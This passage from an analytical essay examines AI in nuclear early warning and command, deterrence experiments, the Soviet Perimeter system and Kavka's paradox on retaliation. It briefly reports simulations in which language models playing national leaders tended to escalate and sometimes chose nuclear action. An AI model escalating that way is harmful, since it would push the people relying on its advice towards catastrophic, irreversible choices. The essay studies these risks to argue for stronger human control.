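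AI does not yet seem to play a large part in American nuclear operations. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than its use for planning and intelligence, though work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Still, the Pentagon is fairly clearly moving towards a larger role for AI. It has a strategy for linking all its forces in one command system, in which AI organises and analyses incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that one aim of the strategy is to integrate nuclear command.

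Suppose a satellite detects a burst of heat over an enemy missile field a few years from now. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could compare the heat with the signatures of past launches, combine it with radar and intelligence data, and look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Operators would still have to judge whether a real launch was an attack, which takes political and military knowledge that the software may lack.

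Someone then briefs the president. A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and QOSHE's *When it comes to nukes and AI* (2025), a reposted Vox article, estimates that the president might have two or three of those minutes to decide.

| Stage | What AI might do | What a person could still question |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out a possible launch from sensor data | Whether the raw picture shows a missile |
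| Filtering | Discard tracks that do not look like missiles | Very little, unless she can see what it discarded |
| Cross-checking | Compare several sensors and past launches | Whether the sources could share an error |
| Assessment | Summarise what the enemy seems to be doing | Why the enemy would attack now, and in this way |
| Briefing | Draft or rank the president's options | Which options are missing, and whether to wait |
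| Launch | Nothing, if states keep their pledges | Whether the order is authentic, but hardly whether it is right |

Filtering is the hardest stage for an operator to question, because she sees only the result. Engineers decide beforehand how strict the filter should be, and a stricter filter lets through fewer false alarms but misses more real missiles. In Petrov's bunker, people could at least look at the satellite picture and notice that it showed no missiles. A future operator will have less to go on if she receives only a conclusion and a confidence score.

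The same technology could also help an officer depart from procedure when she should, by showing her the weaknesses in its evidence. The position of the sun is easy to calculate, so a program could have shown Petrov's crew that the satellite, the missile field and the sun were almost in line.

A recent scare shows how a person can catch a machine's error. nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a reposted CNN article, describes a false report, circulated in the American military during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials checked where the claim came from and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The officials had a document to examine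 and could ask how the analyst had written it, but a president with three minutes to decide could not make either check.

### When the information is accurate

Even with better software, people could misjudge accurate information. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could help cause a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge. In one scenario, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official interprets this as possible preparation for something worse.

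Slovic and Lin's main evidence is an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, published in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026). Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% of them preferred it to fighting on. Others read that it would kill 2 million, twenty times as many, and 27.6% of them preferred it. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, which means that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

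Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1%, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40%. The larger strike had made the smaller one look moderate, even though participants knew the casualty figures for both.

The experiment tested ordinary citizens considering a first strike, so it doesn't show how a president would respond to a warning. But it suggests that whoever lists the options greatly influences the person choosing from them. If software writes the list, part of the decision happens at a stage that the Biden–Xi statement does not cover. Language models may not write such lists cautiously. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five older models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of twelve newer models had similar results.

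AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. This is compatible with Slovic and Lin's argument, since they also expect a human to give the launch order.

### Giving the human something to control

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements between states that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the Association's director, Kimball, wants the nuclear powers to make a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. Herbert Lin pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that such agreements would be difficult to verify, because inspectors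 can count missiles much more easily than they can check what a program does. He therefore also recommends limits that states impose on themselves.

A country can carry out a fail-safe review without an enemy's agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes such a review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that testing can confirm this, and that human judgement is central. The Initiative thinks AI may have made all three assumptions false. It wants reviews to cover intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support as well as the command system.

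Reviewers could also test whether anyone in the chain can disagree with the machine's assessment. They could feed false alarms into exercises without warning the crews and count how many the crews catch. They could check whether operators can see the raw data and the discarded tracks, and whether the president's list of options always includes waiting. If crews accepted 98 of 100 planted false alarms, there would be very little human control even with a human in the loop.

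Kimball's most useful proposal, which has little to do with AI, is that states abandon plans for prompt retaliation. A president who has three minutes to decide must rely on whatever appears on the screen. If the decision did not have to be made before the missiles landed, there would be time to ask for a second opinion. Faster software does not help if the armed forces use the minutes it saves to launch sooner.

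### A threat that nobody can stop

The best argument against giving someone the power to stop a launch starts from a weakness in nuclear threats. If both sides can destroy each other, carrying out a threat would be suicidal, so an enemy may not believe it, especially if the threat is meant to protect an ally or to win a dispute.

The strategist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then knows that swerving is the only way to avoid a crash. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies this to automated launch. A computer won't take into account that firing would be ruinous unless somebody programs it to, so handing it the decision might make a threat more believable.

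They tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but had not mentioned nuclear weapons. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored this warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it. They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened an immediate nuclear strike. Either he kept the final decision or he had publicly handed it to an AI system, and British and American intelligence confirmed that his order was real.

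The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each explicit version. Those who read that a computer would decide put the chance of a nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. One in five people in the computer group strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with about one in nine in the Putin group.

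The second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and dropped the sentence saying who would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

For the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read all three versions, with the two explicit ones in random order:

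| Members of Parliament | Vague threat | Putin decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a nuclear strike | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of an accidental strike | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians did not find the automated threat significantly more believable, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

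These results give some support to Schelling's logic, but the effect on the politicians was small. The experiments also compared a decision by a leader with a decision by a computer. They did not test the effect of officers who might refuse a leader's order, which is the discretion at issue for a missile crew. And the threat in the experiments was meant to help a country get away with an invasion. A threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own country is already more believable, so automating it would add less credibility.

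Schwartz and Horowitz call automation incredibly dangerous and do not recommend it. Suppose a state whose forces are under human control faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a deliberate nuclear attack. Even an automatic system that deterred every such attack would make things worse if it had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a war by mistake. Nobody could show by testing that the error rate was below that, because there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers to test the system on.

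### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came close to building such a system. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

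So a person still made the decision. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* reports that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. If the men in the bunker decided to fire, they would launch command rockets that would fly over the country and radio the launch order to the surviving missiles.

Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers and designers who spoke about it after the Cold War. It is unclear whether the duty officers' instructions allowed them not to launch. If they had to launch whenever the conditions were met, their role was to confirm the machine's findings. If the planners wanted their judgement, deciding not to launch would have been part of the job, as it arguably was for Petrov.

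Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, defended it as a way of calming leaders down. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. This may have made a mistaken war less likely. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have frightened the Americans. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, now want the United States to build its own dead hand.

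### Kavka's paradox

The officer in the Perimeter bunker would have known that nuclear weapons had exploded and that his leaders were not answering, so he would have had far less reason than Petrov to fear a false alarm. But he would also have had much less to gain by firing, since the attack he was there to deter would already have happened.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described this problem in a 1978 essay, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. He imagined a defender who can probably prevent a terrible attack, but only by sincerely intending to retaliate in a way that would kill many innocent people. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would do no good. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

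Suppose that without the threat there is a 10% chance of an attack that kills 50 million people. With the threat, the chance falls to 0.1%, but retaliation would kill another 50 million. The expected number of deaths is 5 million without the threat and 100,000 with it. Forming the intention to retaliate therefore saves 4.9 million lives on average, although acting on it would kill 50 million people without saving anyone.

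Kavka's conclusion conflicts with the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. That belief is sound in ordinary cases. A man who means to kill his neighbour, and fails only because the neighbour is away, deserves nearly as much blame as a murderer. Kavka thought deterrence is different because the defender adopts the intention to avoid ever having to act on it, and because the intention does good even if the act never happens.

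It is doubtful whether a good person could form such an intention. She knows that if the attack comes, she will have decisive reasons not to fire, so she can't honestly expect to fire. Kavka later illustrated this with a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make them ill for a day. The billionaire pays in the morning if they had the intention, whether or not they later drink the toxin. By the afternoon they will have no reason to drink it, and because they know this at midnight, it is hard to see how they could sincerely intend to. Kavka suggested that a good person trying to deter a nuclear attack might have to corrupt herself, for instance by becoming vengeful enough to intend to fire.

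States can avoid this by giving the job to people who will obey, or to a machine, which needs no intentions. But a machine that nobody can stop will go ahead with the pointless killing, where a person could still change their mind when the moment comes. The machine will also kill people if its sensors are wrong.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, it is also rational to follow it when deterrence fails. This makes sense for someone who will face the same opponent many times and needs a reputation for keeping her word. It is much less convincing after a full-scale nuclear attack, when there may be no later opponent to deter and the people her missiles would kill had no say in what their government did.

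If Kavka is right, an officer may sincerely expect to obey, help to deter an attack for twenty years, and still be justified in refusing once deterrence has completely failed, because her readiness to obey can do no more good. Refusing breaks a promise to her superiors, but that is a small wrong compared with killing a city's inhabitants for no purpose.

However, the officer may not know whether deterrence has completely failed. If the enemy has fired ten missiles and kept a thousand, a limited reply might persuade him to stop, or might destroy missiles he was about to use. A crew in a silo could rarely tell this situation from one in which retaliation would achieve nothing. Kavka's argument therefore supports refusal most clearly for an officer who knows what has happened and what her missiles would hit, and few officers would know both.

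### Officers who might refuse

An enemy who learns that officers may refuse orders has less to fear, but how much less depends on which orders they would refuse. Officers who would refuse only to start a nuclear war do not weaken the threat to retaliate, and they may make the enemy feel safer and less tempted to strike first. Officers who insist on waiting for explosions before retaliating weaken the threat only if the first attack could destroy their country's means of replying. This risk is small for a country with missile submarines hidden at sea.

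Officers who might refuse to retaliate after a real attack weaken deterrence, though often not by much. Suppose an enemy would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as he could gain by attacking. Attacking is worthwhile only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below 1%. If he is sure that the president would order retaliation, but thinks there is an even chance that all the crews would refuse, he still faces a 50% chance of retaliation.

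The possibility that officers will refuse a launch order matters more when the threat is already hard to believe. If the enemy sees only a 1.5% chance that the president would risk a nuclear war for an ally, a 50% chance of refusal cuts the chance of a launch to 0.75%, and the attack becomes worthwhile. The United States therefore has more to fear from officers who might refuse if it relies on nuclear weapons to protect Estonia than if it relies on them only to deter an attack on itself.

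In theory, the best option would be a bluff in which the enemy believed the crews would fire but the crews knew they should not. But thousands of officers would have to keep the secret for decades. If the president did not know it, he might make threats that his own forces did not intend to carry out.
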